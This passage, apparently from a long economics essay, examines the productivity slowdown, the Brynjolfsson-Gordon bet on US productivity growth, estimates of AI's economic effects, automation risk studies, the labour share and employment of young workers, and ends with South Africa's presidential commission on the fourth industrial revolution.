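| 1947 to 1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973 to 1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995 to 2004 | 2.8% |
| 2000 to 2007 (Schwab's figure) | 2.6% |
| 2007 to 2014 (Schwab's figure) | 1.3% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

At 2.8 per cent a year output per hour doubles in 25 years, and at 1.3 per cent it takes 54.

Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Faster productivity growth from 1995 seemed to resolve the puzzle, but growth slowed after 2004, just as smartphones and cloud computing were spreading. Economists who are optimistic about the technology have offered three main explanations: the statistics leave out much of what computers produce, firms need time to reorganise, or the reorganisation itself makes productivity look worse than it is.

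### Free goods and the missing $3 trillion

GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so a free map or search engine adds to it only through advertising. Schwab gave this as one of his two explanations for the slowdown, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee made a similar point. In the Cato Institute's collection *Understanding the Growth Slowdown*, edited by Brink Lindsey, their chapter on the value GDP omits comes directly after one by Gordon.

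In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to account for the whole slowdown. Productivity growth had fallen from 2.8 per cent a year to 1.3. Over almost eleven years, that 1.5-point difference compounds to about 17 per cent, or roughly $3 trillion of an $18 trillion GDP. Free and underpriced digital goods would therefore have had to give the average American over $9,000 more in uncounted value in 2015 than in 2004.

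The largest estimate of the internet's value that Syverson found was less than a third of that. The slowdown had also hit dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that used more digital technology. He also checked whether companies were paying staff to make products that were then given away, which would add the wages to the nation's measured income but leave the products out of its measured output. Measured income did exceed measured output after 2004, but the gap had opened before the slowdown began, and it came from profits instead of wages.

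Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers later produced much larger estimates by asking people how much money they would accept to give up digital services. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), the typical American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps. Across 250 million adults, the figure for search alone comes to more than $4 trillion, larger than Syverson's gap.

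But search engines and email were already in wide use by 2004. An error in the statistics can explain a slowdown only if the error grew, and much of this value already existed during the fast years. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in 2016 that official figures had understated improvements in computer hardware more during the boom than afterwards, so correcting the error made the slowdown slightly worse. Earlier inventions such as piped water and electric light also gave people a great deal of uncounted value. The experiments are good evidence that GDP understates how well off people are, but they don't show that the productivity slowdown was a statistical error.

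### Time to reorganise

Historical precedent supports the second reply. Factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s typically replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came in the 1920s, after engineers had put a small motor on each machine and could lay out the building to suit the work. Electricity and steam each took about 40 years to show up in the productivity figures.

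Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, weighed four explanations for slow growth despite impressive technology: false hopes, bad measurement, gains that a few firms capture at others' expense, and a delay before the technology raises productivity. They thought the delay mattered most. They also noted that electricity's productivity gains came in two bursts with a lull between them. By that analogy, the slowdown after 2004 could be a lull before further gains, whereas Gordon sees it as the end of the gains.

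Their example of what AI might add shows how hard it is to raise productivity across the whole economy. About 3.5 million Americans in private industry worked as drivers. If driverless vehicles reduced that to 1.5 million, the private economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million, so output per worker would rise by 1.7 per cent. Spread over ten years, that is 0.17 points a year. Replacing two million drivers would take a fleet far larger than Waymo's.

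Delay is plausible, but like Schwab's version of the argument it can survive any number of slow years unless its supporters name a date.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed the idea of delay into a theory of measurement. The software, training and reorganisation that a new general purpose technology requires have lasting value, but accountants and statisticians mostly record them as costs. Recorded productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping at first and later rising steeply.

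Suppose a firm has 100 hours of labour a year, and each hour produces $10 of goods. In years two and three it sets aside 10 of those hours to reorganise around a new system. By year four all 100 hours go to production again, and each hour produces 8 per cent more.

| Year | Hours making goods | Hours reorganising | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per hour | Full output per hour |
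|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $900 | $100 | $9.00 | $10.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | $900 | $100 | $9.00 | $10.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $1,080 | $0 | $10.80 | $10.80 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in year two and rises by 20 per cent in year four, although actual productivity stays level and then rises by 8 per cent. Measured TFP is also wrong in year four, because the firm is using $200 worth of know-how that the statistics don't count as capital, so the return on it appears as technical progress.

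From year one to year four both measures show the same gain, so the J-curve changes the timing of growth far more than the total. It can keep lowering recorded growth only if the hidden investment keeps rising. If the firm reorganised for 10 hours every year, its recorded output would be permanently lower, but its recorded growth rate would be correct. To hide one percentage point of growth every year for ten years, American firms would have to raise unrecorded investment to about a tenth of everything they produce. It is therefore hard to explain fifteen poor years with the J-curve, though a few are quite easy to explain.

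The three economists' own estimates suggest as much. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) adds back the hidden investment that goes with computers, software and research, which raises the level of TFP above the official figure by 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent at the end of 2017. Between those dates the correction added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. It had also raised growth before 2004, so a slowdown remains after the correction.

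### The terms of the wager

Brynjolfsson and Gordon registered their bet on Long Bets, a website where people stake money on predictions for charity. Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth in the private nonfarm business sector averages "over 1.8 percent per year" between the first quarter of 2020 and the last quarter of 2029. Otherwise Gordon wins. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here* (McAfee, 2026) quotes the site's wording, which doesn't specify labour productivity, though both men have argued about the bet in those terms. Gordon thought 1.8 per cent was out of line with the record, since growth in the 2010s had averaged 1.1 per cent. The stakes are $400, but Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that he thought of it as "more of a reputational bet" (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025).

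He is well ahead. Growth of 2.3 per cent a year for six and three-quarter years has raised output per hour by about 16.6 per cent:

1.023^6.75 ≈ 1.166

Brynjolfsson needs productivity to rise 19.5 per cent over the ten years (1.018^10 ≈ 1.195). It still has to rise about 2.5 per cent in the remaining three and a quarter years, or a little under 0.8 per cent a year.

| Growth from now until the end of 2029 | Average for the whole wager | Winner |
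|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 1.7% | Gordon |
| 1.1% (the 2010s, as Gordon had it) | 1.9% | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.5% (2007 to 2019) | 2.0% | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.3% (the pace since 2019) | 2.3% | Brynjolfsson |

These calculations start from the level of productivity at the end of 2019, so they include growth during the first quarter of 2020. Starting from the first-quarter level instead makes little difference, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated at the time that productivity fell at an annual rate of only 0.9 per cent in that quarter. With that starting point, Brynjolfsson needs growth of about 0.6 per cent a year.

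So to win, Gordon needs either slower growth than in the decade that made him pessimistic or a large downward revision. In March 2026 the bureau cut its estimate of hours worked, which raised productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. If future growth were 1.5 per cent, it would take a downward revision about twice that size for Gordon to win. In August 2026, fourteen forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson's side a 66 per cent chance. That looks low, though some of the forecasts may be old.

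Brynjolfsson's lead owes something to luck, because the bet's starting point came just before the pandemic. In 2020 restaurants, hotels and shops closed, and because output per hour is low in those industries, the average for the workers who remained jumped. About a quarter of the rise since the end of 2019 was already present in the 2020 average. The March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the annual changes after that as 2.1 per cent in 2021, −1.5 in 2022, 2.0 in 2023, 3.0 in 2024 and 2.2 in 2025. They average about 1.5 per cent, the same as in 2007 to 2019. Measuring from 2020 is unfair to Brynjolfsson, since some of that year's jump was bound to reverse when workers returned to the closed industries. The last three years, which average 2.4 per cent, are better evidence for a change of pace.

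### Did AI do it?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, nearly double the average of the previous decade. An article from *The Economist*, republished by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, had estimated 1.9 per cent for the same year, slightly below the long-run average. The official figures, published in March, were 2.2 per cent comparing whole years and 2.8 per cent comparing the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2024, so both sides could claim to have been about right.

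The J-curve is a reason for caution. Recorded growth overstates true growth in a harvest phase, as it does in year four of the example. If Brynjolfsson is right that the economy is in this phase, some of the recorded growth is a delayed return on earlier investment, though it would still count towards the bet.

Even Brynjolfsson's allies don't credit chatbots with the pickup in productivity. McAfee reports Rock's view that the statistics are probably now showing the effects of the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to have contributed. (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Rock co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.) Federal Reserve staff economists are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably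 reflects developments that predate generative AI. The Census Bureau estimates that only about 17 per cent of American firms were using any kind of AI in March 2026.

Economists also disagree about whether technology of any sort is responsible. When demand is strong, firms run their machines for longer and their staff work harder, so output per hour rises without new technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that tries to remove this effect, using changes in hours per worker as a sign of how intensively firms are using their staff and machines. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, used that series to dispute Brynjolfsson's reading. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, applies two corrections to measured growth of about 2.5 per cent, one for hours and one for how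 intensively firms use their capacity, and concludes that the boom disappears under either one.

Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD reached a similar conclusion using a different method. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 had not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling on the 2026 data (冯, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, July 2026). He spoke before the third quarter, when output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. One quarter is weak evidence, however, and the bureau had first estimated that quarter's growth at 3.6 per cent.

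Data centres add a lot of capital, which can raise labour productivity without raising TFP. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, describes work by Federal Reserve researchers who see the same combination in the 1990s, before the internet boom. If the parallel holds, TFP should follow. CSIS rejects the parallel, saying today's data look nothing like those from the internet build-out.

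Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, has tried to estimate these effects. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the data centre boom. He found that building the data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by November 2026. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes people richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6 per cent.

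The first figure is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. A $100 server from abroad adds $100 to investment and $100 to imports, which are subtracted from GDP. The figure doesn't contradict Furman's earlier and much-quoted estimate that data centres and related spending made up about 90 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, because that estimate did not subtract imports.

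Both November figures are about demand, and Furman left productivity out of the simulation. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he guessed that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019. That is about a thirtieth of the 16.6 per cent rise, so Brynjolfsson would be winning the bet even without AI's contribution.

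### One formula, two answers

Forecasts of what AI will add to TFP differ by a factor of ten or more, and two of the best-known start from the same equation. Daron Acemoglu used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

He used a study of what language models and computer vision can do, which implied that 19.9 per cent of tasks were open to AI. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saves about 27 per cent of the labour cost of a task, and since labour is a little over half the total cost, he put the overall saving at 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade.

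Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with other readings of the evidence in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Much of the difference comes from the first two inputs. The second column below is an illustration, not their own calculation, but it gives a result close to their median without changing the cost saving.

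| | Acemoglu | With larger inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks open to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Of those, profitable within ten years | 23% | 80% |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% | 48% |
| Cost saving per task | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.9% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.67 points |

Acemoglu's inputs look dated. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to build a system for each job, whereas a language model is ready to use on computers the firm already owns. The models of 2026 can also do far more than those on which he based his list of tasks. But his cost saving comes from experiments on fairly simple work, such as customer service and short pieces of writing, and it may be smaller where people can't quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Brynjolfsson's study of customer service agents, for example, found the largest gains, of 34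 per cent, among the least experienced.

Others have forecast labour productivity instead. Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to raise it by 15 per cent over ten years once firms had widely adopted it, or about 1.4 points a year. Furman's best guess is that growth will settle at about 2.5 per cent, up from 1.5, and he dismisses Silicon Valley's talk of 10 per cent. He thinks AI is currently making some firms less productive, because they have hired people to work out how to use it, while most firms barely use it and perhaps a tenth have learned how and gained a lot. If he is right, much of the economy has yet to reach the bottom of the J-curve.

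Gordon expects AI to help a little. "It's not going to be a revolution," he told Marketplace, comparing recent inventions unfavourably with the change from horses to trucks and from trains to aeroplanes. Yet the formula would have underestimated the earlier inventions he rates so highly. An economist who applied it to electricity in 1900 would have counted the savings on gas lamps and steam engines but missed the refrigerator and the radio.

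## Jobs, pay and the labour share

Brynjolfsson may well win his bet with Gordon, but faster productivity growth doesn't guarantee that most workers will be better off. He and McAfee argued in *The Second Machine Age* that the link between productivity growth and most workers' gains had already broken in the United States, and called the break the "Great Decoupling".

They explained it to Bernstein and Raman (2015), in *The Great Decoupling*, an interview for Harvard Business Review, using four measures: GDP per person, output per hour, the number of jobs, and the income of the median household, which has half of all households above it and half below. All four rose together for more than three decades after the Second World War. Median income began to falter in the 1980s and job growth after 2000, while GDP and productivity kept rising. The book by Brynjolfsson and McAfee has these figures:

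| Measure | Figures |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, 1973 to 2011 | up 1.56% a year |
| Median hourly wage, 1973 to 2011 | up 0.1% a year |
| Median household income, 1999 and 2011 | $54,932 and $50,054 |
| Labour share, 1947 to 2000 average and late 2010 | 64.3% and 57.8% |

Over 38 years, those growth rates raise output per hour by about 80 per cent and the median wage by about 4 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee blamed technology mainly because inequality had also grown in Sweden, Finland and Germany, which have very different taxes, unions and welfare systems. This is a good argument against a purely American cause, but a weaker one against causes that many rich countries shared, such as competition from China, which Brynjolfsson accepted might explain about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing jobs.

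The claim about jobs has fared worst. The figures behind it stopped soon after a deep recession, when employment was near its low point. American employers then added about 22 million jobs between early 2010 and early 2020 while productivity grew slowly, roughly the opposite of what the decoupling implied. Median household income also recovered and by 2019 was well above its 1999 peak.

The World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) gave a more precise forecast, a net loss of over 5 million jobs in 15 economies within five years. That was about 0.3 per cent of the nearly 1.9 billion workers in those economies. Schwab described the outlook from the same survey as "flat". The United States alone gained about nine million jobs between 2015 and 2019, before the pandemic.

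### Which pay and which prices

The gap between pay and productivity partly depends on how economists adjust for inflation. They usually adjust output using the prices of everything businesses produce, including machinery and computers, and wages using the prices of what households buy, such as rent and medical care. Household prices have risen faster. Suppose output per hour rises by 80 per cent, producers' prices triple, and household prices rise to 3.6 times their old level. If pay rises in line with the dollar value of what workers make, it reaches 5.4 times its old level but buys only 50 per cent more. A gap of 30 percentage points appears even though workers' share of income has not changed.

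In *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008), the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein adjusted pay and productivity for inflation with the same price index. He also counted benefits such as health insurance, on which employers had been spending more. Measured this way, average pay grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1970 to 2006 and productivity by 1.9 per cent.

Feldstein used average pay, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee were writing about the median. If ten people each earn $20 an hour and one of them gets a rise to $200, the average goes from $20 to $38 and the median stays at $20. In *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015), Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, attributed about two-thirds of the gap between productivity and median pay from 1973 to 2014 to unequal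 pay and the falling labour share, and the rest to the difference in prices. So the typical worker's pay did lag behind productivity, but comparing 80 per cent with 4 per cent exaggerates how much of the gap comes from changes in how income is shared.

Whether technology caused the gap between productivity and pay is harder to establish. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in *Productivity and Pay* (2017) that if technology were the cause, the gap should widen fastest when productivity is growing fastest. They found little sign of this in American data since 1973. When productivity growth was one percentage point higher, median pay growth was about 0.7 to 1 point higher, so the two were still linked even though other forces were holding pay down. Their test can miss a technology that replaces workers without raising productivity much, such as a self-checkout till, but the technologies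 celebrated in *The Second Machine Age* are ones that raise productivity substantially.

### Cheaper machines and the labour share

Schwab wrote that half of the fall in the labour share came from the falling price of investment goods, such as machines and computers. The estimate comes from *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman of the University of Chicago. McAfee cited the same study when he told Bernstein and Raman that labour's share had fallen in 42 of 59 countries, so the two books are not independent evidence on this point.

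Cheaper machines do not automatically reduce labour's share, because a firm that buys more machines also pays less for each one. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. In the simplest version of the model:

new capital share = old capital share × (new price of capital ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

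Suppose capital starts with 36 per cent of income and its price falls by a quarter relative to other goods.

| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (Karabarbounis and Neiman) | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 64.0% |
| 0.7 | 33.0% | 67.0% |

With an elasticity of 1.25, labour loses 2.7 points, about half of the five-point fall that Karabarbounis and Neiman found worldwide. But most studies estimate an elasticity below 1, which would mean that cheaper machines raise labour's share. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval used data on individual factories to put it between 0.5 and 0.7 for American manufacturing. Schwab treated it as settled that cheaper machines lower labour's share, but whether they do depends on this disputed elasticity.

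Economists have other explanations for the decline in the American labour share. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that about a third of it came from how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between pay and profit, and they thought the most likely cause of the rest was firms moving labour-intensive work abroad. Dongya Koh and colleagues (2020) attributed the decline to statisticians starting to count software and research as investment, which raised the income credited to capital but not wages.

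*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by David Autor and colleagues, offers the explanation closest to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's own. It finds that labour's share fell little in the typical firm, but that sales moved to a few very productive firms that spend a small part of their revenue on wages. This fits what Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book said about superstars better than what it said about machines replacing workers.

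Labour's share has continued to fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent of American nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since records began in 1947. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right about the direction, but the cause is still in dispute.

### What the Detroit comparison leaves out

Schwab illustrates the same shift by comparing Detroit in 1990 with Silicon Valley in 2014, a comparison he took from a *Financial Times* article by two McKinsey consultants. Three companies in each place had combined revenue of about $250 billion, but Detroit's employed 1.2 million people and Silicon Valley's employed 137,000.

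The figures fit a comparison of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler with Apple, Google and Facebook. The carmakers made many of their own parts. When General Motors spun off its parts division, Delphi, in 1999, some 200,000 workers went with it, all of whom had counted as "Detroit" in 1990. Apple relies on outside suppliers, and in 2013 its inspectors audited sites where nearly 1.5 million people worked. Many of them also made things for other brands, so counting them all as Apple's would overstate its workforce, but excluding them all leaves out most of the labour in an iPhone.

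Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company's own staff produce, because it includes money the company pays its suppliers. Economists prefer *value added*, which is revenue minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. If a company sells a phone for $600 and pays suppliers $300, its own workers and capital account for the other $300. Using value added would narrow the gap in output per worker, but Google and Facebook buy in much less than Apple, so they would still look very different from a carmaker.

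The comparison also depends on which companies are chosen. Amazon, which is as much a product of the internet as Google, had about 154,000 employees in 2014 and has had more than 1.5 million since 2021, more than Detroit's three companies had in 1990. Most of them work in warehouses and delivery, usually for less than a unionised car worker earned. The lower pay is evidence of spread, but Amazon's workforce doesn't support the claim that digital companies need hardly any workers.

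### New industries and slow change

Schwab's other evidence was that only 0.5 per cent of American workers had jobs in industries that did not exist in 2000. But this measure misses new kinds of work inside old industries, where they often appear, as when a hospital hires a data analyst. According to MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs*, Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, cited Autor's estimate that about 60 per cent of today's job roles did not exist 80 years ago. He also said that personal computers had eliminated 3.5 million American jobs and created 19 million. He works for a company that sells AI, and past job growth may not be repeated, but these figures show why counting new industries gives too gloomy a picture.

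In *False Alarmism* (2017), Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, drew a different conclusion from slow job creation. They used census records going back to 1850 to measure how much each occupation grew or shrank relative to total employment in each decade. They found that occupations changed in the two decades to 2015 at only 38 per cent of the rate from 1950 to 2000. By their measure, American occupations changed more slowly in the years when Schwab described the speed of change as unprecedented than at any other time on record.

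This is a strong objection to both books as descriptions of the years before they came out, but it is less informative about the years that followed. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers, in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), also found that the years from 1990 to 2017 were unusually stable, but that change had picked up since 2019. Retail sales jobs, for instance, fell by a quarter between 2013 and 2023.

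### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Much of the fear about jobs came from one estimate, which Schwab repeated, that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The estimate appeared in *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning expert Michael Osborne, both at Oxford.

Frey and Osborne matched a US Department of Labor database describing what each occupation involves to 702 occupations covering 138 million workers. With a group of machine learning researchers, they then marked the 70 occupations they felt surest about as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data.

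To rate the others, Frey and Osborne chose nine scores from the database that measure skills and conditions that computers handled poorly. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). An algorithm used the 70 marked occupations to estimate how these scores related to the marks, then gave every occupation a probability between 0 and 1. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and made up 47 per cent of employment, while those below 0.3 counted as low risk and made up 33 per cent.

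They tested the algorithm a hundred times by training it on half the marked occupations and having it predict the other half. Its accuracy score averaged 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This shows that the researchers' judgements followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right.

People have read more into the 47 per cent figure than the study contains. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and the creation of new jobs. Their time frame was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". The figure also depends on the cut-off, because it counts every worker in an occupation scored at 0.71 and none in one scored at 0.69. Schwab kept the word "risk" and the vague dates, but he added that jobs would disappear much faster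 than in earlier industrial revolutions, which the study had not measured.

ITIF (2017) objected that Frey and Osborne had relied on the government's scores instead of examining all 702 occupations themselves. Some of the results were odd, with fashion models, school bus drivers and barbers all rated at high risk of automation.

People with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but a survey of individual workers showed that only 24 per cent of such clerks did their job without group work or face-to-face contact. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, reported this finding and was published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). When the researchers rated workers by their own tasks, they put 9 per cent of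 American jobs at high risk. A later OECD study estimated that 14 per cent of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk and that another 32 per cent would change substantially.

### What happened to the listed occupations

The shorter of Frey and Osborne's two periods has now passed. The employment figures below for underwriters and therapists come from ITIF (2022) and cover 2013 to 2021. The others are approximate and compare Bureau of Labor Statistics counts for 2013 and 2023.

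| Occupation | Probability | Change in US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | down by more than half |
| Insurance underwriters | 0.99 | up 16.4% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | little change |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | up by about a quarter |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | up by more than a quarter |
| Recreational therapists | 0.003 | down 8.9% |

Across all occupations, ITIF found a correlation of 0.26 between the risk score and job losses, which means the scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation. That is weak but of some use. From 2019 to 2024, too, employment did worse in high-risk and medium-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, although wages rose in all three groups.

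Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at 11 occupations often cited as threatened by automation. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* reports that they grew by 13.9 per cent on average between 2008 and 2018, and that the number of interpreters and translators grew by 49.4 per cent despite free translation software. His figures end before language models arrived. The economy as a whole had 17 million more jobs a decade after the 47 per cent estimate, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research arm.

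Frey and Osborne also got the order wrong. They expected computers to take over transport, factory and office work first, then slow down for years before reaching work that needs creativity and social skill. But language models can already write and converse, while people still drive trucks. According to Fortune (2023), the two revisited their study that year and asked whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects.

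### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best evidence that AI is now affecting jobs comes from Brynjolfsson himself. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with and divides them into five groups.

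They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would stand at 110 for every 100 in 2022, but it stands at 89:

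89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

This is a shortfall of 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent by the same measure in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to help them do the tasks. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

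Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen present these findings as descriptions, not as proof that AI is the cause. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) lists reasons for caution: the gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Brookings, a Washington research institute, adds over-hiring during the pandemic, remote work, tariffs and immigration. The strongest reply is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that interest rates don't explain why the losses fall on the young and on the tasks people hand over to AI.

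SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing makes the effects harder to attribute to AI, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022.

Results vary across the wider research, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Several recent studies compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not, instead of comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI. This could better isolate AI's effect, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may have been hiring more or fewer people for other reasons.

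In August 2026 Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction". Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes his forecast that by 2030 AI will be enormously more capable, productivity will be growing faster, and unemployment will be within its historical range. This forecast is more specific than anything he and McAfee wrote about jobs in 2014, when they explained how technology might lead to lasting unemployment but gave no date.

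He is more worried about training, because companies that hire few beginners now will have fewer experienced people to promote later. He described the labour market as closing off entry to people starting their careers. This concern can't yet be tested with employment figures, because someone who failed to find a first job at 22 in 2023 is only 25 in 2026.

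## South Africa's adoption of the fourth industrial revolution as policy

Brynjolfsson worries that AI is closing off first jobs for young Americans, but in South Africa first jobs were scarce long before AI. In early 2019 about 27 per cent of the labour force was out of work, including more than half of those aged 15 to 24. In February 2019 President Cyril Ramaphosa made the fourth industrial revolution (4IR) a national project. He warned Parliament that unless South Africans understood and embraced the change, "the promise of our nation's birth will forever remain unfulfilled" (South African Government, *President Cyril Ramaphosa appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution*).

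### The commission and its report

Ramaphosa asked a Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution to write a national strategy. Its terms of reference covered research, skills, infrastructure, small firms, the digital divide, funding and a way to measure results. About 700 people applied to join. The government announced 30 members in April 2019, and the number later rose to 33.

Ramaphosa chaired the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution but soon passed the role to his communications minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, by her own account in its *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020). The deputy chair was Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI researcher who ran the University of Johannesburg. ITWeb's *Industry heavyweights appointed to 4IR commission* (2019) highlighted the heads of the mobile operator Vodacom and the pay-television company MultiChoice, and an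 executive from Cisco. The members also included trade unionists and Bernie Fanaroff, a radio astronomer who had once organised metalworkers.

The commissioners adopted Schwab's definition of the revolution but changed his account of its history. Their timeline starts with the pyramids of Kush, in what is now Sudan, and includes Mapungubwe, a southern African kingdom that was trading gold abroad by the twelfth century. They wanted to show that South Africans had never lacked ability, and that an "interrupted history" explained why most of them had gained so little from earlier industrial revolutions.

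The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution made eight recommendations: invest in skills, set up an AI institute, create a state-led research platform for advanced manufacturing, secure public data and open it to innovators, subsidise new industries, build infrastructure, update the law, and appoint a council to coordinate the work. It also wanted the state to own some data centres, fibre-optic lines and undersea cables.

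Other findings in the same report point to more basic needs. Domestic workers were the country's largest group of employees, and only about 54 per cent of people used the internet. The commissioners called the decline of water and energy supply the "single-biggest threat to South Africa", yet their recommendations include energy as one part of the infrastructure item.

### What the government carried out

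The commissioners asked for a timetable that all of society could monitor. In June 2022 the columnist Steyn wrote in *SA lags several African countries on AI policy* that the government had not implemented any of their recommendations. Dwolatzky and Harris had already found, in *Huge gap between SA's 4IR strategy and what commission recommends*, that the proposals were far removed from actual conditions.

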